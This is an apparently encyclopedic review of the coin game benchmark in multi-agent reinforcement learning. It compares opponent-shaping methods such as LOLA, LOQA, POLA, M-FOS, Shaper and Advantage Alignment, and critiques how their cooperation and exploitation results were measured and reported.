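The coin game has the same conflict of interest as the prisoner's dilemma, but unlike a matrix game, it has no single action labelled "cooperate". Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear, and a player collects a coin by stepping onto it. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player therefore cooperates by collecting coins of their own colour and leaving the other player's coins alone.

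### What the game adds to the prisoner's dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced the game in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* to test amTFT, their reciprocating method that doesn't try to shape its partner's learning. They wanted a dilemma in which cooperation and defection are sequences of moves. On their 5×5 board, reaching a coin can take several steps, and none of the four actions (up, down, left and right) is cooperative by itself.

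The input is also larger than in a matrix game. A policy receives a stack of 5×5 grids of zeros and ones marking the positions of the players and the coin. One coin and two players can be arranged in about 31,000 ways, compared with the five states of a memory-one matrix game. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore used a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images.

The board doesn't show who took the last coin. A policy that takes only the current board as input can't reciprocate, because it can't distinguish a partner that leaves the other agent's coins alone from one that takes them. To reciprocate, agents need either a network with memory or a separate record of what the partner has done.

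Copying the partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does, makes no sense in the coin game. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried a strategy called Grim, which defects for the rest of the game once its partner departs from the move that a trained cooperative policy would have made. But a partner can reach the same coin by several equally harmless routes, so a harmless move can trigger Grim. Two Grim agents averaged 2 points each per game, the same as two defectors. amTFT instead estimates how many points the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and punishes only when the total passes a threshold.

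The table gives the row player's average score over 1,000 games per pairing. The cooperator is a network trained to maximise both players' total reward, and the defector is one trained to maximise its own reward.

| | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A defector scores higher than a cooperator when the opponent always cooperates (109 versus 68), but lower when the opponent plays amTFT (32 versus 65). These are the same incentives as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

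In these scores, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 41 points and its partner loses 124, about three times as much, because the owner of a stolen coin loses the 2-point penalty and also the point it would have earned by collecting the coin itself. The scores are consistent with a game with about 68 coins of each colour. The defector would take all 68 of its own coins and 41 of its partner's, for 109 points. The cooperator would take its remaining 27 coins and lose 82 points in penalties, for −55, almost exactly the published score.

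### What a share of own-colour coins is worth

Several papers measure cooperation by the share of pickups that match the collector's colour. Call this share m, and suppose that both players collect equally often. For each coin collected, a given player has a 1/2 chance of being the collector, which earns 1 point. There is also a 1/2 chance that the other player collected it, and in a fraction 1 − m of those cases the coin was the wrong colour and costs the given player 2 points. Its expected score per coin is

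1/2 − ½ × 2(1 − m) = m − 1/2

Greedy players take every coin they can reach, so half their pickups match and each player's expected reward is 0. With full cooperation, it is 1/2. If a fraction m of a pair's pickups match, the pair therefore achieves 2m − 1 of the possible gain from cooperating, which is only half at m = 75%.

The formula fails if one player collects more coins than the other. In the reconstruction above, when a defector meets a cooperator, 95 of the 136 coins (70%) match their collector's colour, although one player scores 109 and the other −56. Unless a paper also reports each player's score, readers may not be able to tell from the match rate that one player is exploiting the other.

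The match rate also doesn't measure how quickly agents collect coins. Two agents that collect only their own coins but wander before reaching them have a perfect match rate and a low score per step.

### LOLA's original experiment

Foerster and colleagues used the coin game to test whether LOLA works with neural networks when exact returns aren't available. Each agent had a recurrent network with 32 hidden units and two convolutional layers for reading the board. The agents estimated their gradients from batches of 4,000 sampled games, with a discount factor of 0.96. Foerster and colleagues trained each kind of pair 10 times.

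| Pair | Own-colour share | Expected points per coin | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learners | About 50% | 0 | 0% |
| LOLA | About 80% | 0.3 | 60% |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | About 60% | 0.1 | 20% |

The last two columns are calculated with the formula above. Foerster and colleagues report only that the naive learners collected coins indiscriminately, which corresponds to 50%.

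LOLA clearly changed what the agents learned, but "cooperation" describes the 80% result better than the 60% result. At 80%, one pickup in five still takes the other agent's coin. At 60%, two in five do, and the pair gains only a fifth of what it would gain from full cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues blame the weaker result on errors in the models that the agents fitted to each other's actions. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA was sensitive to how policies are represented in the prisoner's dilemma, and this sensitivity may also have contributed.

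All three results come from self-play. Foerster and colleagues didn't test the trained agents against a scripted defector in this game, so the 80% could come from reciprocity or from agents that mostly leave the other's coins alone regardless of what the other does.

### LOQA: cooperation with itself, little loss to a defector

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, did run that test. LOQA shapes the opponent using estimates of how much the opponent values each action. The researchers trained each agent against itself and stored copies of its earlier versions, on a 3×3 board with 50-step games. They then froze the agents and played 10 seeds of LOQA in a league with POLA, M-FOS and two scripted players, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

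LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two scripted cooperators. LOQA agents averaged −0.05 against the scripted defector, and POLA agents averaged −0.03. Doing well on both tests is much better evidence of reciprocity than LOLA's match rate.

Two scripted cooperators collect 0.35 coins each per step, or 0.7 in total. If the LOQA agents collected coins at the same pace, about 93% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. They got about 86% of the possible gain, compared with 60% for LOLA.

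Removing either the self-play or the stored copies made the agents less cooperative with each other and easier for the defector to exploit. Some of LOQA's success therefore comes from its choice of training partners, not only from its shaping term.

The paper's main text gives a discount factor of 0.7, but its appendix lists 0.96, so it is unclear which was used. The difference matters because retaliation in the coin game takes several moves, and a reward five steps away keeps 17% of its value at 0.7 but 82% at 0.96.

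#### Larger boards

Aghajohari and colleagues also trained three seeds of LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on boards of up to 7×7. On a larger board, a player that has lost a coin must walk further to retaliate, so it is less likely to discover retaliation through random exploration. To compare boards, the researchers multiplied each score by the longest possible distance between a player and a coin. An agent passed their "strong" threshold if this adjusted score was at least 0.2 with its own kind and at least −0.2 against the defector.

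Every LOQA run passed on boards up to 6×6, and two of three passed on 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any board larger than 3×3. LOQA reached each threshold at least ten times faster.

The "strong" threshold is low, though. The longest distance on a 3×3 board that wraps around at the edges is 2 steps, so an adjusted score of 0.2 means 0.1 points per step, less than a third of the full-cooperation score. On the 7×7 board, the longest distance is 6 steps, and the threshold falls to 0.033 points per step. Two cooperators who walk straight to their own coins would average about 0.14. An agent that collected coins as quickly as they do could pass with a match rate of only 62%, close to what LOLA achieved with opponent modelling.

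The comparison also favours LOQA somewhat, because POLA and M-FOS ran with the settings from their original code on every board, while LOQA ran with the settings that worked for it on 3×3, but with a larger batch. The result is good evidence that LOQA needs less retuning as the board grows, but weaker evidence that the other two can't learn on larger boards.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* starts from the same model of the opponent as LOQA and reduces shaping to a simple product. An action's advantage is how much more return it brings than the player's average in that situation. At step t, the method replaces the agent's own advantage A¹ₜ in the ordinary policy gradient with

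A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where A²ₜ is the opponent's advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum covers the agent's own earlier advantages in the game. If red has done well so far, perhaps because blue left its coins alone, the sum is positive and red's update favours moves that are good for blue. If blue has been stealing, the sum is negative and the update favours moves that hurt blue. Reciprocity is thus visible in the update itself.

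The league for Advantage Alignment included LOQA, POLA, M-FOS, the scripted cooperator and defector, and a random player. Ten seeds of each method played ten seeds of every other for 50 games of 16 steps, scored by average reward. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the scripted cooperator, and the scripted defector didn't exploit them. Their results were similar to LOQA's.

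The match against the scripted cooperator is a useful addition to the usual tests because it can expose extortion, which a match against a defector can't.

Advantage Alignment's similarity to LOQA is expected, because the paper proves that the two shaping terms differ only by a factor that depends on how likely the opponent was to choose its action. All four of LOQA's authors also worked on Advantage Alignment, and the evaluation follows LOQA's protocol. Advantage Alignment is therefore only partly independent support for LOQA. Lee and colleagues left both methods out of their coin game tournament after failing to reproduce the methods' prisoner's dilemma results, so the tournament doesn't provide an outside check.

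The paper also gives the penalty for a stolen coin as 3 points, while the other papers use 2. If that isn't a misprint, each player's expected score per coin becomes 1.5m − 1. Full cooperation still earns each player 1/2 point per coin, but greedy players lose 1/4, and a pair needs a match rate m of two thirds to break even.

### The versions differ

These papers share a name for the game but not a single set of rules.

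| Version | Grid | Coins on the board | Colour of next coin | If both arrive together | Steps per game | What the policy uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5×5 | At most one | Random, after a pause | Not stated | About 500 in training | Board |
| Foerster and colleagues | Not in main text | One | Random | Red collects, in the original code | Not in main text | Board and memory |
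| Zhao and colleagues | 3×3 | One | Alternates | Both collect | 50 | Board and memory |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | 3×3 to 7×7 | One | Not stated | Not stated | 50 | Board, both players' last actions and memory |
| *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* | 3×3 | One | Red or blue | Not stated | 16 | Board and memory |
| Lee and colleagues | 3×3 | Two, one of each colour | Same as the coin just taken | Both collect | 16, of which 15 count | Board and the coin each player last took |

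The number of coins has the largest effect on scores. With one coin, a cooperator has to wait whenever the coin belongs to its partner. Zhao and colleagues give the maximum cooperative score as 1/3 per step. This follows if the board wraps around and a new coin never appears under its owner. Four of the other eight cells are one step away and four are two steps away, so each coin takes 1.5 steps on average. Each player gets half the coins, or one every three steps.

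With two coins, neither player has to wait for a coin to collect. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, a new coin can appear on any of the nine cells, including the player's own, where the player collects it in one step by staying put. Collecting a coin takes 13/9 steps on average, so each cooperator earns about 0.69 per step. A score of 0.3 would therefore be close to the full-cooperation score with one coin but less than half of that score with two.

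Shorter games leave less room for reciprocity. At 1.5 steps per coin, a 50-step game has about 33 coins and a 16-step game about 11, so an agent that retaliates only after losing a coin gives up a larger share of its score in the shorter game. The smaller boards also weaken the claim that the game needs image-like input. With one coin, a 3×3 board has at most 1,458 arrangements, few enough for a lookup table if the policy didn't also need memory.

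When both players collect the same coin at once, each gets 1 point and the coin's owner also loses 2, so their combined score is 0. The formula m − 1/2 still gives the right average if a tie counts as two pickups, one matching and one not.

### Which scores can be compared?

Scores are safe to compare within a single experiment, as with LOLA's 80% and 60%, the results within LOQA's league, and those within Advantage Alignment's league. LOQA's scores are also roughly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' POLA scores, because both papers use a 3×3 board, one coin and 50-step games.

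The LOLA scores in the POLA paper are not comparable with the 2017 results because Zhao and colleagues corrected the tie rule, used a different gradient estimator and a larger network, and shortened the games. Lu and colleagues report M-FOS's results as total returns, which can't be converted to a match rate without the number of coins.

Dividing each score by the score for full cooperation puts some of the others on one scale, where LOLA gets 60%, LOQA 86% and amTFT 93% (63 points out of 68). These percentages don't establish a ranking, because the difference in difficulty remains. amTFT also had an advantage over the shaping methods, since Lerer and Peysakhovich trained its cooperative policy directly on both players' total reward.

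A score scaled between the best and worst methods in a tournament is less informative, because the best method gets 1 however little it cooperates. In Lee and colleagues' coin game, DUOS had the highest self-play score of the five entrants but averaged only 0.014 points per step, about 2% of full cooperation. However, its agents started with untrained policies and had only 16 episodes to learn.

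## Why is the coin game criticised as weak evidence?

The coin game gave the first evidence that gradient-based shaping works outside matrix games, with neural networks and cooperation that takes many moves. Much of the criticism comes from shaping researchers. Jakob Foerster, LOLA's first author, also co-wrote the papers that introduced POLA, M-FOS and Shaper, and each of them casts doubt on an earlier coin game result or on the game itself. Some objections concern particular experiments, and others apply however carefully the game is run.

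### The original code favoured the red player

Zhao and colleagues report that the original code contained bugs, including one that always gave the coin to the red player when both players reached it at the same time. They say these bugs make LOLA's 2017 coin game results irreproducible. In their version, both players collect the coin when they tie. In their earlier experiments, splitting the coin equally gave very similar results.

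The fault matters because greedy players tie often. Suppose there is one coin on the board, both players always take a shortest path to it, and they can share a square. After their first tie they stand on the same square, so they are equally far from every later coin and tie for that too. On a 3×3 board that wraps around, the chance of a tie after an untied coin is 3 in 7 (if new coins appear only on empty squares), so the players soon tie for every coin. They then earn the following:

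| Pair | Red's points per coin | Blue's points per coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both greedy, red wins ties | 1 | −1 |
| Both greedy, both collect tied coins | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the fault, red earns more when both players are greedy than when both cooperate, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for red. If the players tie for a share τ of the coins and split the rest evenly, red earns τ per coin from mutual greed, which is more than it earns from mutual cooperation when τ is above 1/2. Players who navigate badly tie less often, so τ is lower for them.

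The fault did not necessarily inflate LOLA's result. Red wins tied coins of both colours, so a greedy pair still takes its own colour about half the time. The fault also gave red less reason to cooperate, which should have made cooperation harder to learn. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners played the same faulty game and took coins indiscriminately, so LOLA did change what the agents learned, although the game they played was not the one the paper describes.

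#### What happened in the corrected game

In the corrected game, LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect all the time, and their later training was highly unstable. Zhao and colleagues used a look-ahead rate of 0.003 and got similar results with seven other rates between 0.001 and 0.2. They also tried a few other learning rates and two look-ahead steps, but neither change made reciprocity more consistent.

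Besides the tie rule, Zhao and colleagues changed the estimator, the network and the length of the games from the 2017 experiment. They note that the new network may be harder to train. They don't report a test that changes only the tie rule, so any of these changes could have caused the failure.

The comparison between LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE is much better controlled, because both methods used the same game, network and estimator, and POLA-DiCE becomes LOLA-DiCE if it takes a single outer step and drops its penalties. POLA-DiCE agents scored close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 point per step when they played each other. Against a scripted player that always took the shortest path to the coin, they scored close to 0, which is about the best available. So agents can learn to cooperate in the corrected game without cooperating with everyone.

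POLA agents cooperated slightly less when they had to infer their opponent's policy from its moves, probably because the inferred policies were noisy. Training also took about a day on a GPU for each random seed, more than twice as long as in the full-history prisoner's dilemma.

The fault and the failed rerun undermine the claim that LOLA scales to neural networks in this game, but they don't affect POLA's result, which came from the corrected version.

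### A failure in a game without a dilemma

Lu and colleagues left LOLA-DiCE and Meta-MAPG, the relative of LOLA that looks several steps ahead, out of their coin game experiments. They explained that earlier work had found no significant results for either method in a simplified version with a fully cooperative reward. The original experiment is only weak evidence for a severe criticism of these methods. The criticism would be severe because a method that can't cooperate when both players want the same thing is unlikely to do so when their interests conflict.

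The experiment comes from *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021). Their method, MBOM, simulates how an opponent might improve its policy, then weights the simulated policies by how well they match the opponent's actual moves. They designed it mainly for competitive games and used the coin game to check that it also worked in a cooperative task.

In this task, both agents learned to maximise "the sum of rewards". If that means the two players' rewards added together, collecting a coin of one's own colour adds 1 to the total and collecting one of the other colour subtracts 1. Neither agent then gains by taking the other's coins, so they can cooperate without reciprocity. The results for PPO agents fit this reading. They quickly learned to cooperate in this task but took coins indiscriminately in M-FOS's version, where each agent had its own reward.

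LOLA's shaping term also does a different job when the players share a reward. If V is the shared return, the term is proportional to

(∇₂V)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V = ½ ∇₁‖∇₂V‖²

which pushes player 1 towards policies that make player 2's gradient steeper. This might help player 2 learn faster, but a test of it can't show whether LOLA makes a selfish player cooperate.

Yu and colleagues report that LOLA-DiCE learned too slowly and had not cooperated within 200 iterations, which they attribute to the inefficiency of estimating the opponent's gradients. But 200 iterations is a short run. If each iteration was one LOLA-DiCE update, the whole run had only as many outer steps as a single POLA-DiCE update in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

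The result for Meta-MAPG is even weaker evidence about shaping. Meta-MAPG normally trains against a set of opponents first, but this task had no training set, so the method reduced to ordinary policy gradients. Its agents learned to take coins of either colour, for a combined score of zero. Because the reward was shared, neither agent gained anything by taking the wrong coins, so the agents had failed to learn the task.

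Lu and colleagues are therefore right that neither LOLA-DiCE nor Meta-MAPG succeeded, but the experiment gave them little reason to leave both methods out of a game with a real conflict of interest. As a result, M-FOS faced only PPO and other M-FOS agents in their coin game. Their results show that M-FOS can exploit a naive learner there, but not that it does better than gradient-based shaping.

### Competent players can starve beginners

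A model-free shaper meets a new, untrained opponent at the start of each learning run. By the end of training, the shaper is an expert at collecting coins, while each new opponent still has to learn how to reach one. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* reports that a shaper could hold back its opponent's learning by taking every coin first.

If the shaper takes n coins, half of each colour, and its opponent takes none, the shaper scores n and the opponent scores −n. This can look like successful exploitation, but the opponent does badly because the shaper took coins of the opponent's colour, not because the shaper taught it to leave the shaper's coins alone.

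The paper proposes training a naive learner until it can play the game well, freezing it, and testing whether a new learner can learn to collect coins against it. The frozen agent has never learned to shape, so if the new learner fails, the cause is the difference in competence. New learners did struggle in this test.

The researchers then gave each agent an egocentric view, a view of the board centred on itself. This loses no useful information, because only relative positions matter on a board that wraps around. With two players and two coins on a 3×3 board, it reduces the number of possible arrangements from 6,561 to 729, so a new learner can learn more from the few coins it collects. With this view, new learners learned to collect about as many coins as a pre-trained opponent or either of two scripted greedy players.

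The table gives average scores per episode in the paper's main coin game experiment. In every row, the agent's opponent is a naive learner.

| Agent | Mean: agent, opponent | Median: agent, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd (GS) | 5.44, −4.17 | 4.48, −2.63 |
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 3.46, −1.73 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 3.13, 2.27 | 3.19, 3.28 |
| M-FOS, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.94, −0.23 | 0.24, 0.82 |
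| Pre-trained naive learner | 0.70, −0.30 | 0.07, 1.48 |

The pre-trained learner outscored its opponent by an average of only 1 point, compared with 8 for Shaper. Knowing the board better therefore doesn't explain Shaper's results or those of GS. Shaper also outscored opponents that had more time to learn, averaging 5.21 to their −4.84 when they learned for 5,000 episodes.

Once Shaper was taking its opponent's coins and the opponent was leaving Shaper's alone, about 25% of the coins Shaper picked up were its own colour. If that rate held throughout and both players collected the same number of coins, the mean scores imply that each collected about 6.7 coins per episode and that about 85% of the opponent's were its own colour. On this rough estimate, the opponent collected plenty of coins but had learned to leave most of Shaper's alone, which is what exploitation by shaping should produce.

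#### What this means for M-FOS

The original M-FOS result looks less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and it scored 44.26 while its opponent, a naive learner, scored −24.62. According to their settings, each of the opponent's learning runs lasted 16 episodes of 16 steps. If the scores are totals for a whole run, M-FOS averaged about 2.8 per episode and its opponent −1.5. This conversion is probably about right, because it gives two PPO agents 0.27 each, close to the 0.47 and 0.26 that two naive learners averaged in the later experiments.

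In the original game, M-FOS led by about 4.3 points per episode. In the later experiments, M-FOS trained by reinforcement learning led by only 1.2 points, hardly more than the pre-trained naive learner did. Part of the original lead may therefore have come from depriving untrained opponents of coins, but the two experiments used different implementations and settings, so the comparison can't prove this.

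Lu and colleagues also show that the naive learner takes a growing share of its own coins when it plays M-FOS. This is some evidence of shaping, because a learner that merely couldn't reach any coins would have no particular reason to prefer its own colour.

When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.56 points, or about 1.3 per episode. Full cooperation would earn about 5.3 per episode on a board with one coin, and more with two. Lu and colleagues call the agents' performance good, but by this estimate it is at most about a quarter of the cooperative maximum. Starvation can't explain the score, because neither agent was a beginner.

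The same objection is weak against LOLA and POLA in self-play, where both agents start untrained and learn at the same time. It applies mainly to claims that a model-free shaper exploits new learners, and the check against a pre-trained agent addresses it reasonably well.

### The board gives away past moves

GS scored highest against naive learners, ahead of Shaper, even though it has no memory for tracking an opponent's thefts and retaliating. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* argues that this is because the current board often reveals past moves, and concludes that the game is a poor test of behaviour that extends over many steps.

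Its example is a board with both players and a coin on the same square. In this version, a collected coin reappears in the same colour on a random square, so both players must have gone for the same coin, which then reappeared underneath them. If the coin is blue, the other player has just defected by taking one of blue's coins. A policy without memory can retaliate by treating this arrangement as a signal to take the other player's coins.

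#### Checking the 0.12% figure

The paper says that this arrangement could otherwise arise only if all the objects started on one square, and gives a probability of 0.12%. The experiments used a 3×3 board, so if every object starts on a random square, the probabilities are as follows:

| Objects that start on the same square | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both players and one particular coin | 1/81, or 1.23% |
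| Both players and at least one of the two coins | 17/729, or 2.33% |
| Both players and both coins | 1/729, or 0.14% |

None of these is 0.12%. The first is almost exactly ten times as large, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The older 5×5 board doesn't explain the figure either, because it would give 0.16% for both players and one particular coin. The conference version of *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* still gives 0.12%.

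After a tie, the coin reappears under the players one time in nine. If each episode has one tie, about 11% of episodes contain a shared square because of a tie, compared with 2.3% because of the random start. About five in six of these arrangements would then follow a tie, so the clue is still informative after the correction, though less decisive than it would be at 0.12%.

The clue is also fairly rare, because the coin is elsewhere after eight ties in nine. Seeing two players on the same square without a coin is a more common but less reliable sign of a recent tie, because players can also meet there by chance.

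#### Does GS use these clues?

The evidence that an agent without memory can succeed is stronger than the evidence for why it does. The paper does not report testing whether GS relies on these clues, for example by preventing coins from reappearing on occupied squares. GS's scores also show exploitation, which may not require retaliation, because a fixed policy could shape a learner by making some coins easier to collect than others.

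A high score in the coin game doesn't show that an agent remembers and responds to past behaviour. Matching pennies tests memory better, since GS won nothing there.

How much players can infer about past moves from the board depends on the version of the game. In LOLA's original game, the next coin has a random colour, so players couldn't tell from a coin under both of them who had defected. In POLA's version, the colours alternate, so players can infer the last coin's colour from the current one, but not who took it.

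This criticism only slightly weakens claims about reciprocity, because an agent that uses the board to recognise a defector and then stops cooperating is still reciprocating. POLA's high scores in self-play and near-zero scores against a defector are therefore still good evidence of conditional behaviour, though they don't show that the agents needed memory for it.

### Own-colour pickups don't show reciprocity

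Foerster and colleagues measured cooperation by the share of coins that matched the collector's colour and by the total points per episode. Both rise when agents take fewer of each other's coins, whatever the reason. An 80% share, about what LOLA achieved, could come from very different pairs:

| Pair | Own-colour share | Red's points per coin | Blue's points per coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each retaliates against theft, and one pickup in five is a theft | 80% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
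| One pickup in five is a theft, however the other behaves | 80% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue takes only its own coins, but red also takes 40% of blue's | 80% | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The pairs in the first two rows would respond differently to a new opponent, but their scores with each other are identical. In the third row, red exploits blue. The pair's combined score is the same in all three cases, so LOLA's total points don't show which one occurred. The third case is a real possibility for the 2017 runs, because red won every tie.

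An agent's own-colour share can rise because it is being exploited. For example, the naive learner that took more of its own coins against M-FOS also lost many points.

Later experimenters dealt with this by reporting more than the match rate. Zhao and colleagues reported the share of own-colour coins, the agents' average score with each other and their score against a scripted defector. The defector test is the important addition because, without one, LOLA's 80% result shows restraint between training partners but not reciprocity.

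Testing against one scripted defector still doesn't cover every opponent that might exploit an agent, and a tree search did exploit POLA agents. POLA's coin game results support the claim that its agents respond to open defection, but not the claim that no opponent can exploit them.

### Researchers still use the game

Researchers still use the coin game despite these criticisms. Lee and colleagues included a version in their 2026 tournaments that avoids two of the problems. Ties favour neither colour, and each policy receives a record of the coin each player last took. This version is a fairer test of whether agents can learn to reciprocate through a sequence of moves, but it no longer tests memory.

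The self-play scores in that tournament were very low after only 16 episodes of learning. They are evidence about how quickly the methods learn, but add almost no support for the claim that shaping produces cooperation.

Papers also still cite older coin game results as evidence of cooperation. For example, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) wrongly describes M-FOS's exploitation of a naive learner as cooperation.

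## Do the results carry over to larger environments?

Agents trained with opponent shaping cooperate in environments much larger than the coin game, but almost none of these agents were trained with LOLA itself. Most of the evidence comes from two successors, Shaper and Advantage Alignment, which don't differentiate through an opponent's learning step. In several of these environments, the agents also cooperate by means other than reciprocity.

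### Why LOLA is rarely tested on anything larger

LOLA's shaping term becomes noisier as games get longer. LOLA estimates the mixed derivative from sampled games by multiplying each reward by two sums, one per player. Each sum has a term for every move that player has made so far. An ordinary policy gradient uses only one sum. If the terms are independent, a reward ten times as far into the game adds about ten times as much variance to an ordinary gradient estimate, but about a hundred times as much to the mixed derivative estimate.

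Memory is another obstacle. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) call LOLA impractical for language models because its memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. Memory use does grow this way if the software stores every mixed derivative, which for two 7-billion-parameter models would mean about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. It can calculate the shaping term without storing them all, but it still has to keep a record of the opponent's simulated update, and that record grows with each extra look-ahead step. Lee and colleagues add that gradients taken through long learning runs can explode because learning amplifies small changes.

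Simulated games add to the computation required, as with POLA's 600 batches per update. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, ruled out Best Response Shaping partly because a single coin game run takes about 48 GPU-hours. They left out LOLA because it needs higher-order derivatives and had done poorly in simpler games. LOLA is therefore absent from larger environments mostly because of its computational demands and earlier results, and it might still work there. Even the 2026 tournaments of Lee and colleagues used no environment larger than the coin game.

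### The "in the Matrix" games

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* tested Shaper in grid worlds adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. In these "in the Matrix" games, two players move around an 8×8 grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. Each sees only part of the grid and only its own inventory. A player holding at least one coin changes colour to show it is ready to interact. Either player can then fire a beam at the area in front of it, and if the beam hits a ready player, both receive a payoff.

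That payoff depends on the players' inventories. A player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins counts as cooperating with probability 25%. After an interaction, both players freeze for five steps and see each other's inventories, then reappear elsewhere with the coins restored.

These are the average scores per episode in the prisoner's dilemma version, over 100 seeds. The opponent is always a naive learner.

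| Agent | Agent's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Pre-trained naive learner | 6.33 | 6.96 |
| Naive learner, trained alongside its opponent | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Shaper and its opponent each earn about four times as much as two naive learners. Knowing the environment well isn't enough for this result, since the pre-trained learner scores low. The training method matters about as much as the design, since M-FOS gains 8 points by switching to evolution and Shaper scores only 7 points more than that version.

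The scores also show who gets the better deal. If the two players' shares of cooperate coins are p and q, player 1's expected lead in an interaction is

(T − S)(q − p)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S is the cooperator's payoff. The player with the less cooperative inventory therefore earns more. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd scored well below their opponents, so they must have been the more cooperative side, whereas M-FOS exploited naive learners in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

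Two things make the scores harder to interpret. An episode can contain several interactions, so a pair can raise its score by interacting more often as well as by cooperating more. The runs also seem to vary more than the published figures suggest. The paper reports a standard deviation of 1.28 for M-FOS's score, but the median score, 10.47, is about 5 points below the mean. A median can't be more than one standard deviation from the mean. If the reported figures are really standard errors, the standard deviations are about 13 points for M-FOS and 11 for Shaper.

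#### Is removing defect coins reciprocity?

Shaper collects almost every coin during the first 20 episodes, especially the defect coins. Its opponent is left with mainly cooperate coins and earns its first rewards while holding them, so its updates make it more likely to collect cooperate coins later. Eventually about 40% of Shaper's coins and 60% of its opponent's are cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for naive learners.

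At least at first, Shaper shapes its opponent without reciprocating. It makes defection difficult by taking the coins that defection requires, whereas tit-for-tat responds to defection in a way that makes it unprofitable. An opponent that already knew how to defect might reach those coins first. Playing Shaper against a trained defector would show whether it also punishes defection, but the published opponents were naive learners and other shapers.

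The same approach brought only a small gain in the matching pennies version. Shaper scored 0.14 per episode, M-FOS 0.11 and the Good Shepherd 0.

### How Advantage Alignment differs from LOLA

Advantage Alignment uses LOQA's model of the opponent instead of simulating a learning step, so it needs no second derivatives and works with standard methods such as PPO. It still requires access to the other agents' rewards during training.

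*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that if the gradients for different actions and states are independent of each other and equal in size, LOLA's shaping term multiplies one player's advantages by the other's, as Advantage Alignment does. The main difference is that LOLA judges a move using the agent's own advantages from that move onwards, while Advantage Alignment uses the agent's advantages before the move and the opponent's advantage at the move itself.

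The paper also proves that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't pull agents away from one, whether the equilibrium is tit-for-tat or mutual defection.

With more than two players, the extra term for player i is

βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aⁱₖ) × (sum of the other players' advantages at step t)

The bracket is the same for every other player, so if one neighbour has harmed player i, the update pushes player i to act against the whole group, including neighbours who cooperated. A policy might still learn to single out the neighbour who caused the harm, but this term does not train it to do so.

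#### A negotiation with a mild dilemma

In the paper's negotiation game, two players repeatedly divide items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. Both know the values, and each bids between 0 and 5 for every item. If the bids add up to more than 5, the players share the item in proportion to their bids.

PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on both players' combined reward cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against a scripted defector. Unlike tit-for-tat, they opened by defecting in the published example and became cooperative over several rounds.

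The conflict of interest is weaker than in LOLA's prisoner's dilemma. A greedy player that takes half of an item it values at 1 gains 0.5, and the other player loses 2.5. Each point a player gives up by cooperating therefore gives its partner 5 points, compared with 2 in LOLA's game. Before discounting, a player gains by cooperating if the partner's reciprocity gap is above 0.2, compared with 0.5 in LOLA's game. Zhao and colleagues found that even LOLA with neural networks mostly cooperated when each point given up gave the partner 4.

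Training was also unstable, so for each agent the researchers evaluated the saved version that had the highest return during training. The results show that training can reach a good policy, but not that it converges to one.

#### Seven agents sharing apple bushes

Commons Harvest Open, a Melting Pot environment, is much harder. Seven agents each see only their surroundings, as raw pixels, and earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once a patch is empty. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if they all do, the apples run out permanently.

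In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained for a billion steps scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and no competing method averaged more than 0.94. This is the strongest result for opponent shaping in a large environment, but it comes from the best of ten training runs. If each run had only a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would still succeed 89% of the time.

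The winning policy was not especially reciprocal either. The researchers tried three values of β, which sets the strength of shaping:

| β | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Agents eat apples as fast as they can |
| 1 | Agents guard a bush, zap anyone who approaches and eat with moderate restraint |
| 2 | Agents rotate between bushes and leave some apples on each |

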